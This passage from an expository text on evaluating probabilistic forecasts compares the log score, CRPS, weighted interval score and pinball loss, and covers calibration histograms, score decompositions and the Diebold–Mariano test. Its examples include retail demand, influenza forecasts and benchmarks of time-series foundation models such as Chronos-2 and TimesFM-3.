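A reconstructed log score can favour either model, depending on the tails that the analyst adds. In the table, Cauchy tails worsen the perfect quantile model's score by about 0.08, as much as a density model loses by being 1.4 times too wide. Normal tails would have worsened it by almost nothing, because the true distribution is normal.

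The comparison can also favor the quantile model. If the retailer's demand is 400 units, the density model with mean 102 and standard deviation 27 has a log score of 65.1. The quantile model, as calculated earlier, gets 40.3 with normal tails and 10.1 with Cauchy tails. These better scores depend on tails the quantile model did not forecast, whereas the density model is scored on its own forecast of the tail.

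The two models should also receive the same inputs. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) found that letting their model use related series and known future events raised its average improvement over a simple baseline by 4.1 percentage points. If a quantile model has this information and a density model doesn't, the comparison measures the effect of the extra information as well as the effect of the output's form.

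### Equal deciles, different tails

Two density models can have the same decile score and still differ greatly. Suppose one forecasts a standard normal distribution, and the other forecasts the same distribution between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles but has Cauchy tails beyond them. Each tail comes from the Cauchy distribution that matches the normal's two outermost deciles on that side. The two models have the same nine deciles, so their pinball losses at those deciles are equal whatever the outcome.

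The probability of an outcome above 4 is about 0.00003 under the normal tails and 0.023 under the Cauchy tails, which is about one such outcome every 32,000 periods under the normal tails and one every 43 under the Cauchy tails. If the outcome is 4, the log score is 8.92 for the normal tails and 5.02 for the Cauchy tails.

The exact CRPS differs only slightly between the two models. If the normal forecast is correct, its expected CRPS is 0.564 and the other model's is 0.572. The log score is more sensitive to this kind of error, with an expected difference of 0.08, and it can be used here because both models have densities.

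A density model also assigns probabilities to outcomes beyond its 0.9 quantile, but the decile score doesn't measure how accurate they are. If the model ties with a quantile model on this score, those probabilities could still be very accurate or badly wrong.

### When the log score and the WIS disagree

Two density models can be compared with both kinds of score, and the scores can rank them differently. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with two negative binomial distributions, a standard family for counts, and an outcome of 190, far higher than expected under either forecast.

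| | Forecast F | Forecast G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 31.0 | 26.8 |
| 0.95 quantile | 118 | 128 |
| Log score | 9.37 | 9.69 |
| WIS on 23 levels | 103.9 | 87.8 |

F has the better log score because it is more spread out and has a slightly heavier tail. It assigns a probability of about 1 in 12,000 to a count of exactly 190, while G assigns about 1 in 16,000. G has the better WIS because its quantiles are generally closer to 190.

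The disagreement begins only far out in the tail, for outcomes above 175, where F's heavier tail outweighs its lower mean and gives it the better log score. For an outcome of 150, G also has the better log score, 7.05 against 7.49.

Bracher and colleagues suggest thinking of the outcome as the number of hospital beds needed on a certain day. A planner who prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have 118 beds under F and 128 under G. Both numbers are far too low, but G would have left the planner better prepared.

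Over many forecasts, the log score and the WIS rank the two models the same way whenever one of the models is right, because both scores are proper. If both models are wrong, the scores can disagree however much data there is, because they penalize errors differently. For standard normal outcomes, a forecast that is 1.5 times too wide has a slightly better expected CRPS than one that is always 0.35 too high, as the earlier comparison of grids showed. But its expected log score is worse, 1.55 against 1.48.

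Real forecasts also show this disagreement. For the 26 influenza models that Bracher and colleagues compared, the WIS agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS but only moderately with the log score. Each model's scores were averages over weeks, regions and horizons of one to four weeks.

Two related models, FluOutlook_Mech and FluOutlook_MechAug, account for part of the gap. They had comparatively good interval scores but exceptionally poor log scores. Their forecasts were fairly accurate in the centre but too narrow, with tails that were too light. The contest capped the penalty in these log scores, so the uncapped scores could only have been worse.

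LANL_DBMplus, Protea_Cheetah and Protea_Springbok were the top three models on every score, so the choice of score mattered most for models with a specific fault in the tails.

### The case for each score

The log score depends only on the density at the outcome. Suppose demand is 125 units. One forecaster puts almost all her probability between 119 and 124, and another puts almost all of hers between 20 and 25. If both give 125 a density of 0.0001, both have a log score of 9.21, but the second forecaster's pinball losses are many times larger.

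Bracher and colleagues cite the statistician Robert Winkler's argument that a score with this property suits questions of inference, such as which model explains the data better. A score that takes distance into account is reasonable for many decisions. For example, a shop that expected 122 customers and got 125 is in a much better position than one that expected 22.

Rescaling the outcome, even by taking its logarithm, does not change how the log score ranks models, which is also a practical advantage for inference. Rescaling can change how pinball loss ranks them, as it did for the two demand models scored earlier in units and in logarithms.

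The strongest reason to use the log score is its large penalty for outcomes that a forecaster treated as almost impossible. For example, if a forecast spreads probability evenly between 50 and 150 units of demand, and demand is 150, the log score is 4.6 and the CRPS is 33.3. If demand is 151, the log score is infinite, while the CRPS rises only to 34.3. A hospital that relied on the stated maximum of 150 might care a great deal that demand exceeded it.

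Because of the same sensitivity, one bad week can decide a log score comparison that covers several years, and a small change in an assumed tail can greatly change that week's score. The CRPS and the WIS need no cap like FluSight's, because they grow only in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

Bracher and colleagues recommend distance-sensitive scores for COVID-19, where forecasts often missed by a wide margin. They add that the log score may be more appropriate if a single misguided forecast would do serious harm. They leave the preferences of public health officials to further research, so their recommendation is a judgement about the harm from forecast errors, which nobody had measured.

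Pinball-based scores also work for more kinds of forecast, including quantiles, densities, simulated outcomes and single values. A comparison that includes a quantile model therefore has to use them, despite their weaknesses in the tails.

### Controlled comparisons of the two kinds of output

Most comparisons between published models don't separate the effect of the output type from differences in training data, model size and inputs. Two studies held more of these fixed.

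Schulz and Lerch compared eight ways of correcting wind-gust forecasts from the German weather service. The raw forecasts came from 20 weather simulations reaching up to 21 hours ahead, and the observed gusts came from 175 weather stations. The study used data from 2010 to 2015 for training, with 2015 set aside for choosing model settings, and data from 2016 for testing.

Three of the methods were neural networks. One produced the parameters of a distribution, another the coefficients of a quantile function built from Bernstein polynomials, and the third a histogram. The other methods also included both density and quantile models, such as a gradient-boosted distribution and a random forest that forecasts quantiles.

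All eight methods gave calibrated forecasts, and the networks significantly outperformed the other methods. Using weather variables other than wind gusts, such as temperature, pressure and cloud cover, also significantly improved the forecasts. Flexible models with more information therefore did better, in more than one output format. Among the simpler methods that output a distribution, the truncated logistic, normal and generalised extreme value distributions differed only slightly in performance.

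The study tests a Bernstein network, which outputs the whole quantile function rather than a short list of quantiles. The network's success shows that a model can do well without a standard family of distributions, but the result may not carry over to a model that outputs nine deciles.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test of quantile outputs on five pretrained time-series foundation models, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. They replaced only the last part of each network, which turns its internal representation into a forecast, with a quantile output, a normal distribution, a Student-t distribution or a mixture of four families. They trained all the replacements on the same data and tested them on six data sets, including shop sales, blood glucose and reported crimes.

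Adler and colleagues computed quantiles from the density outputs and compared them with the outcomes, as in the procedure above. They then measured the average gap between each decile's level and the share of outcomes at or below it. The quantile, Student-t and mixture outputs had very similar gaps on all six data sets. The normal output had larger gaps in most cases, and its intervals were consistently too wide.

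Adler and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution is too inflexible. A small example shows how this could make its intervals too wide. Suppose 95% of errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 5% have a standard deviation of 10. The normal distribution with the highest likelihood has a standard deviation of 2.4. Its 80% interval contains 96% of the outcomes, because the rare large errors increase its standard deviation.

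These results suggest that the choice between quantiles and a flexible density matters less than the choice between a flexible and a rigid density. However, all five models were originally trained with quantile outputs, so their internal representations may suit that format. A density model trained from the start by maximum likelihood might behave differently. The main measure also covers only the levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so a Student-t output with good tails and a quantile output with no tails could score equally well.

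### How benchmarks score time-series models

Benchmarks of time-series foundation models commonly use an average of pinball losses as an estimate of the CRPS. Adler and colleagues explain that this average replaces the CRPS because some models output only quantiles and the CRPS can be hard to compute. Haugland and colleagues call their baseline-adjusted decile score nCRPS.

Many recent models output exactly these nine levels. Fu and colleagues evaluated the nine deciles from Zeus on the widely used GIFT-Eval benchmark. A fifth of outcomes should fall outside the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, yet Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, describe nine quantiles spanning that range as a full probabilistic view of the uncertainty.

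TimesFM-3 had the best average rank among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, for both point and probabilistic forecasts. It also came first in IND-Eval, with an nCRPS of 0.473, ahead of the nearly tied TiRex-2 and Chronos-2. These comparisons are fair for deciles but provide no evidence about which model is best at the 0.99 level.

Haugland and colleagues ran TimesFM-3 with an option that sorts its quantiles, but they list no such option for the other two models. This favours TimesFM-3, though probably by very little, since Chronos-2's quantiles rarely cross.

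*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that continuously collects new data, so models forecast values that do not yet exist. It treats a single-value forecast as a distribution with all its probability on that value, so the forecast's CRPS is its absolute error.

For standard normal outcomes, this rule makes a model that always forecasts the true median look 29% worse than one with perfect deciles, although both forecast the same median. The rule is right if users will receive only the single value, but it understates how well the model could forecast, because an analyst could add intervals based on past errors, as Haugland and colleagues do for their seasonal baseline.

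Wen and colleagues ranked 12 models on 10 data sets. The table shows average ranks (1 is best) for a point score, root mean squared error, and for the CRPS estimated from quantiles.

| Model | Point score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA (a classical model) | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

The two models with the best CRPS ranks have different outputs. Moirai-2.0 outputs quantiles, and Toto-1.0 outputs a mixture of distributions.

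TimesFM-2.5 had the best point forecasts but, oddly, a worse CRPS rank than ARIMA. On the three static benchmarks, it was close behind Chronos-2, which ranked first on the CRPS. Wen and colleagues attribute its worse rank here to poor robustness when the data change over time. But scoring a model's single value instead of its quantiles would also produce this pattern, so anyone relying on this ranking should first check which of the two was scored for each model.

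The reversal was not stable either. In four weekly CRPS rankings on the same benchmark, the lead alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. So the evidence that static benchmarks mislead about probabilistic forecasts is weaker than it appears from the first ranking.

### What Chronos-2 gained and lost by switching to quantiles

The original Chronos model divided the range of possible values into bins and forecast a probability for each bin in the next period. It drew a value at random from this forecast, added it to the history and repeated the process for the following period. Many runs gave a set of simulated paths, one per run.

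Chronos-2 outputs 21 quantiles for every future period at once. Ansari and colleagues trained it with the pinball loss on transformed data. The transformation subtracts the mean of each series, divides by its standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large values. This reduces the influence of outliers. Because the transformation is increasing, reversing it turns the predicted quantiles into quantiles on the original scale. Reversing it on a forecast of the mean would not generally give the mean on the original scale.

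The training loss is thus a consistent score for quantiles, but its function g differs from that of the ordinary pinball loss that benchmarks use. For an imperfect model, the transformed loss puts less weight on large errors than the benchmarks do.

The largest gain is speed. The model forecasts up to 1,024 periods in a single pass, and it forecasts 100 series in less than a second on a mid-range graphics processor. The quantiles also have no sampling noise. This could account for part of any improvement over a model that samples a few paths, since estimating deciles from 20 draws raises the expected decile score by 4–5% even for a perfect model.

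Chronos-2 also outputs the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, which are hard to estimate from a few simulated paths. Ansari and colleagues compared it on the 90%, 95% and 98% intervals only with other models that output extreme quantiles, which makes the test fair. Chronos-2 had the best result in 23 of 24 combinations of measure and interval over three benchmarks.

The quantile format also made it easy to compare the model with very different forecasters. The European RespiCast hub combines forecasts of respiratory illness from epidemiological and statistical models. Ansari and colleagues scored Chronos-2 and the hub's combined forecast with the WIS relative to a common baseline, over 67 forecast dates and 31 countries. Chronos-2 was competitive with the hub's forecast one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons.

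Separate weekly quantiles mainly lose the dependence between weeks, which simulated paths include. For example, if demand in each of two weeks is normally distributed with mean 102 and standard deviation 27, the 0.9 quantile of total demand is 253 units when the weeks are independent and 273 when they are perfectly correlated.

Adler and colleagues tested models that forecast a long horizon in pieces, using earlier forecasts as inputs for later ones. Simulated paths gave better-calibrated forecasts than a method that follows each quantile separately. But TiRex and YingLong, which forecast the whole horizon directly, tended to be better calibrated still. This is some evidence that, for single periods, a direct quantile output can replace simulated paths without an obvious loss of calibration.

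Chronos-2 also can't be evaluated with the log score without further assumptions, because it outputs 21 quantiles. The original model's bin probabilities defined a distribution for each next period, so an analyst could score the probability of the bin containing the observed value.

### Which score to use

| Question | Score | What the result does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Which model has better quantiles at the levels both supply? | Mean pinball loss on the shared grid | How good the probabilities beyond the outermost levels are |
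| Which model is better for a decision with known costs? | Pinball loss at the level those costs imply | How good the model is for users with other costs |
| Which density model gave the outcomes more probability? | Log score, for density models only | How far the forecasts were from the outcomes, or how a quantile model compares |
| Which full distribution is closer to the outcomes? | Exact CRPS, for models with full distributions | Whether the extreme tails are realistic |
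| Which model is better in rare, extreme weeks? | Pinball loss at outer levels such as 0.99, if both models supply them | How bad the weeks beyond that level could be |
| Which model has the better median? | Absolute error of the median | Whether its uncertainty is realistic |

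## Checking calibration and whether a difference in score is real

The mean pinball loss combines every kind of error in one number. On nine deciles, the forecast that was 1.5 times too wide and the one that was always 0.35 too high had nearly equal scores, although the first needs narrower intervals and the second needs to be shifted down. A small gap between two models' scores can also be due to chance. The checks below help to find a model's faults and to judge whether a gap would persist with more data.

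### Counting the outcomes

Suppose the retailer's model has issued its five quantiles for 100 weeks, with new values each week. To check calibration, she counts the weeks in which demand was at or below each quantile. The counts are 16, 30, 50, 69 and 83. A calibrated model would give about 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90. The median is right, but the lower quantiles are too high and the upper ones too low. The 80% interval contains demand in only 67 weeks.

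Subtracting neighbouring counts gives a histogram of outcomes over the intervals between the quantiles.

| Where demand fell | Weeks | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 0.1 quantile | 16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 14 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 19 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 14 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Above the 0.9 quantile | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |

On an uneven grid, the bars should show the ratios, because a calibrated model has different expected counts in different intervals. This is a coarse version of the probability integral transform (PIT) histogram, which plots the value of the forecast distribution function at each outcome. A U shape, as here, means that the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. If the forecasts are usually too high, outcomes pile up in the lowest intervals. (Bracher and colleagues describe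 an L-shaped histogram as a sign of downward bias, but its tall left-hand bar means that the forecasts were too high.)

These counts vary by chance even when the forecasts are calibrated. If the weeks are independent, the count at level 0.9 then has a standard deviation of 3, so 83 is more than two standard deviations below the expected 90. With only 20 weeks, the same miscalibration would lower the expected count from 18 to 16.6, a drop of about one standard deviation, which would be easy to miss.

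A model with worse coverage can still have a better score. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead forecasts from two influenza models, KCDE and SARIMA, over the 2016/2017 season. KCDE's 80% intervals contained every outcome and SARIMA's contained 88%, so KCDE's coverage was further from 80%. But KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against SARIMA's 0.35.

### Outcomes equal to a quantile

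Demand will sometimes equal a stated quantile exactly. For the product that sells nothing in three weeks out of ten, the true quantiles at levels 0.1 and 0.25 are both zero. Demand is at or below zero in 30% of weeks, so a correct forecast of zero at level 0.1 looks like a serious error.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) gives a condition that handles such ties. The share of outcomes at or below the quantile should be at least the level, and the share strictly below it should be at most the level. Here the two shares are 30% and zero, so both quantiles meet the condition.

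For the histogram, Bracher and colleagues suggest splitting a tied week between the neighbouring intervals. If demand equals one quantile, the intervals on either side each get half of the week. If it equals two, the three intervals get a quarter, a half and a quarter, and if it equals three, the four get a sixth, a third, a third and a sixth. The rule is approximate. For the product with many zeros, it puts 7.5% of weeks in the lowest interval, where a calibrated forecast should have 10%.

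### Coverage given the forecast value

Coverage can be right overall but wrong in the periods that matter most. Suppose quiet and busy weeks are equally common, and demand is at or below a model's 0.9 quantile forecast in every quiet week but in only 80% of busy weeks. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but a shop that stocks to the forecast runs out in one busy week out of five.

Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Model diagnostics and forecast evaluation for quantiles*, call correct overall coverage unconditional calibration. Conditional calibration is a stronger condition, which requires that the 0.9 quantile of demand be 140 among the weeks in which the model forecast 140, and likewise for every other value it forecasts. Gneiting and Resin prove that the two conditions are equivalent if the forecast error is independent of the forecast value. In the example, the error depends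 on the forecast value because the busy weeks have larger shortfalls.

A quantile reliability diagram checks conditional calibration by plotting each forecast value against the same quantile of the outcomes that followed it. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The uninformed forecaster who always stated 1.81 as her 0.9 quantile also passes this check.

### A coverage test of a foundation model

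Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, tested the coverage of t0-alpha, a time-series foundation model that outputs the same five levels as the retailer's. They tested it on all 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, at the five native levels and at six that their software interpolates (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8).

Pooled over all forecast steps, coverage at the eleven quantile levels was within 1.3 percentage points of nominal for the native levels and 1.1 for the interpolated ones, so interpolation did not visibly worsen calibration. The intervals were slightly too narrow. The 80% interval contained 78.4% of outcomes and the 50% interval contained 47.8%.

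Pooling gives more weight to data sets with many forecast steps. When Meyer and colleagues weighted all data sets equally, coverage at every level from 0.2 upwards was 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points too low, so the quantiles tended to be too low on the small data sets. They also report each level separately because an interval can have the right coverage while both ends are wrong. If 15% of outcomes are at or below the 0.1 quantile and 95% are at or below the 0.9 quantile, the 80% interval contains 80% of outcomes.

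Results were much worse outside the native levels. If a user requests the 0.99 quantile, the released software returns the 0.9 quantile, which covered 89.3% of outcomes. A shop that set its stock at this value would run out about one time in nine instead of one in a hundred. Adding exponential tails through the two outermost quantiles on each side raised coverage at the 0.99 level to 98.4%.

On a subset of 12 tasks, t0-alpha's 80% interval contained 79.8% of outcomes, while Chronos-2's contained 74.4%. Chronos-2 still had a slightly better CRPS on the full benchmark, 0.485 against 0.494, both relative to the seasonal baseline.

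### Splitting the WIS

For the retailer's forecast and a demand of 125, the WIS splits into width and penalties as follows.

| Part | Contributions | Divided by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.1 × 70 + 0.25 × 33 = 15.25 | 6.1 |
| Underprediction | ½ × 25 + 7 = 19.5 | 7.8 |
| Overprediction | 0 | 0 |
| WIS | 34.75 | 13.9 |

The 25 is the median's error, which Bracher and colleagues count among the penalties. The 7 is the distance from the top of the 50% interval to the outcome. Each interval's weight cancels its penalty rate, so a missed interval adds one point, before the division, for each unit the outcome lies outside it. If demand had been 60, the width would still have contributed 6.1, but overprediction would have contributed 22.

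Splitting the score into interval width and penalties, each averaged over many weeks, can explain why one model beats another. KCDE and SARIMA had intervals of similar width, but SARIMA scored worse because its penalties were larger.

Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that a large penalty on one side does not prove bias. For the shop with exponential waiting times, a forecast that gives the true quantiles at the retailer's five levels has an expected underprediction of 2.4 minutes and an expected overprediction of only 0.56 minutes, because long waits lie much further from the median than short ones. Counting the outcomes above and below the forecast median is a better test for bias.

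### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Another way to split the score is to separate the loss due to faults that a simple correction could remove from the loss due to a lack of information. Suppose a model's median forecast was 80 units in three weeks, 100 units in another three and 120 units in another three.

| Forecast | Demand in those weeks | Median demand | Recalibrated forecast |
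|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 83, 90, 98 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 94, 107, 114 | 107 | 103 |
| 120 | 97, 103, 130 | 103 | 103 |

Recalibration replaces each forecast value with the median of the outcomes that followed it. Gneiting and Resin do this by isotonic regression, which ensures that a higher forecast never gets a lower replacement. Here a median of 107 is followed by one of 103, so the algorithm pools those six weeks and takes their median. Any value from 103 to 107 gives the same loss, so we use the smallest, 103. The same pooling method repairs crossed quantiles, but here it runs across forecast values at one quantile level and combines outcomes.

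The average pinball loss is 6 for the original forecasts and 4 for the recalibrated ones. A constant forecast of 98, the median of all nine outcomes, has a loss of 5. These three numbers give the components:

- Miscalibration is 6 − 4 = 2, the loss that recalibration removes.
- Discrimination is 5 − 4 = 1, the advantage of the recalibrated forecasts over the constant.
- Uncertainty is 5, the loss of the constant, which is the same for every model.

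The loss equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 2 − 1 + 5 = 6. The model did worse than a constant forecast, which has a loss of 5, although the model's forecasts contain useful information. Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative, because isotonic regression finds the lowest loss among all nondecreasing functions of the forecasts, including the original forecasts and the constant.

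Miscalibration has an unconditional and a conditional part. Adding 7 units to every forecast corrects the overall coverage and lowers the loss to 5.28. So 0.72 of the miscalibration comes from a constant bias, and the other 1.28 depends on the forecast value.

An analyst can split a mean pinball loss by decomposing the loss at each level and averaging the components. Gneiting and Resin use twice the pinball loss, so their components are twice as large. They applied the split to the Bank of England's forecasts of the 0.75 quantile of inflation. Miscalibration generally grew and discrimination shrank with the horizon, and at horizons of four quarters or more the forecasts scored worse than a constant. The constant is a demanding benchmark because it is computed from the same outcomes, so nobody could have known it in advance.

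The recalibrated forecasts also look better than they should, because they are fitted to the outcomes they are scored against. With nine weeks of data, isotonic regression fits some of the noise, so even a perfectly calibrated model would usually show some miscalibration.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Suppose the retailer runs her quantile model and the density model for 100 weeks, and the density model's mean pinball loss is 0.5 units lower. The Diebold–Mariano test (1995) estimates how often a gap at least this large would arise if the two models had equal expected losses.

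The test uses the weekly difference between the two models' losses. Pairing the losses removes much of the noise, because an unusual week usually raises both. If the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 2 and are independent, their mean over 100 weeks has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2. The gap of 0.5 is 2.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

The loss differences are often not independent. Suppose both models forecast total demand over the next four weeks, and the retailer issues a new forecast every week. Consecutive forecasts share three of their four weeks, so one surprising week affects four forecasts. If the loss differences have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at gaps of one, two and three weeks, the variance of their mean is about four times what it would be under independence, so the 100 forecasts give about as much information as 25 independent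 ones. The standard error doubles to 0.4, the difference in score is only 1.25 standard errors and the p-value is 0.21.

Gneiting and Resin note that even ideal forecasts made several periods ahead have PIT values that are independent only when separated by more than the horizon. The usual correction for this dependence adds the estimated covariances between nearby weeks to the variance.

Forecasts of the same week are also dependent, because an event such as a snowstorm can affect every product in the shop. With 50 products and 100 weeks, the retailer has 5,000 loss differences. If differences in the same week have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is 3.3 times the one calculated by assuming independence. Bracher and colleagues point out that the Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension to several series or places, and that forecasts at several horizons raise similar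 problems. A simple remedy is to average the differences over products, levels and horizons within each issue week, and then test the 100 weekly averages. The result applies to the average over those products and does not identify which of them caused the gap.

Calibration tests have the same difficulty. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests in most applied work because PIT values are often correlated. An analyst who checks five quantile levels at four horizons also runs 20 tests, each of which could give a false alarm. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2024) proposes tests that cover several horizons and levels together.

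### Testing the components

A Diebold–Mariano test compares total losses, so it cannot show whether two models differ in calibration or in information. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) provides tests of equal miscalibration and equal discrimination, with the Diebold–Mariano test as a special case.

An analyst can check calibration by using quantile regression to fit a straight line, a + b × forecast, instead of using isotonic regression. A calibrated forecast has a = 0 and b = 1. The line can be preferable because isotonic regression is prone to overfitting and its large-sample behaviour is unclear for time series. A straight line can miss curved miscalibration, but an analyst can add powers of the forecast to the regression.

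Two models have equal miscalibration if both are perfectly calibrated or both are miscalibrated by the same amount, and the estimates behave differently in these two cases. Dimitriadis and Puke compute a p-value for each case and report the larger, which makes the test cautious because it rejects equality only if both p-values are small.

The example uses daily returns on a stock-index future from 2008 to the start of 2022. Three models forecast the 0.01 quantile, which banks call the Value-at-Risk. HAR uses trading data from within each day, GARCH uses daily returns, and historical simulation takes the quantile of returns over the past 250 trading days.

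| Model | Loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Calibration test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

Historical simulation is the only model that passes the calibration test, but it reacts slowly when a crisis begins, and its loss is 27% higher than HAR's. That difference is statistically significant, unlike the one between HAR and GARCH. Dimitriadis and Puke argue that banking rules based on calibration tests could therefore reject the best forecasts and accept the worst.

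Testing the components can also reveal differences that a test of the total loss misses. In simulations, the new tests detected a difference more often than the Diebold–Mariano test when the models differed in only one component. In surveys about US inflation, professional forecasters usually have lower average losses than consumers, but the difference is typically not significant. Dimitriadis and Puke found similar calibration in the two groups and significantly better discrimination among the professionals. These are mean forecasts, but the method works the same way for quantiles.
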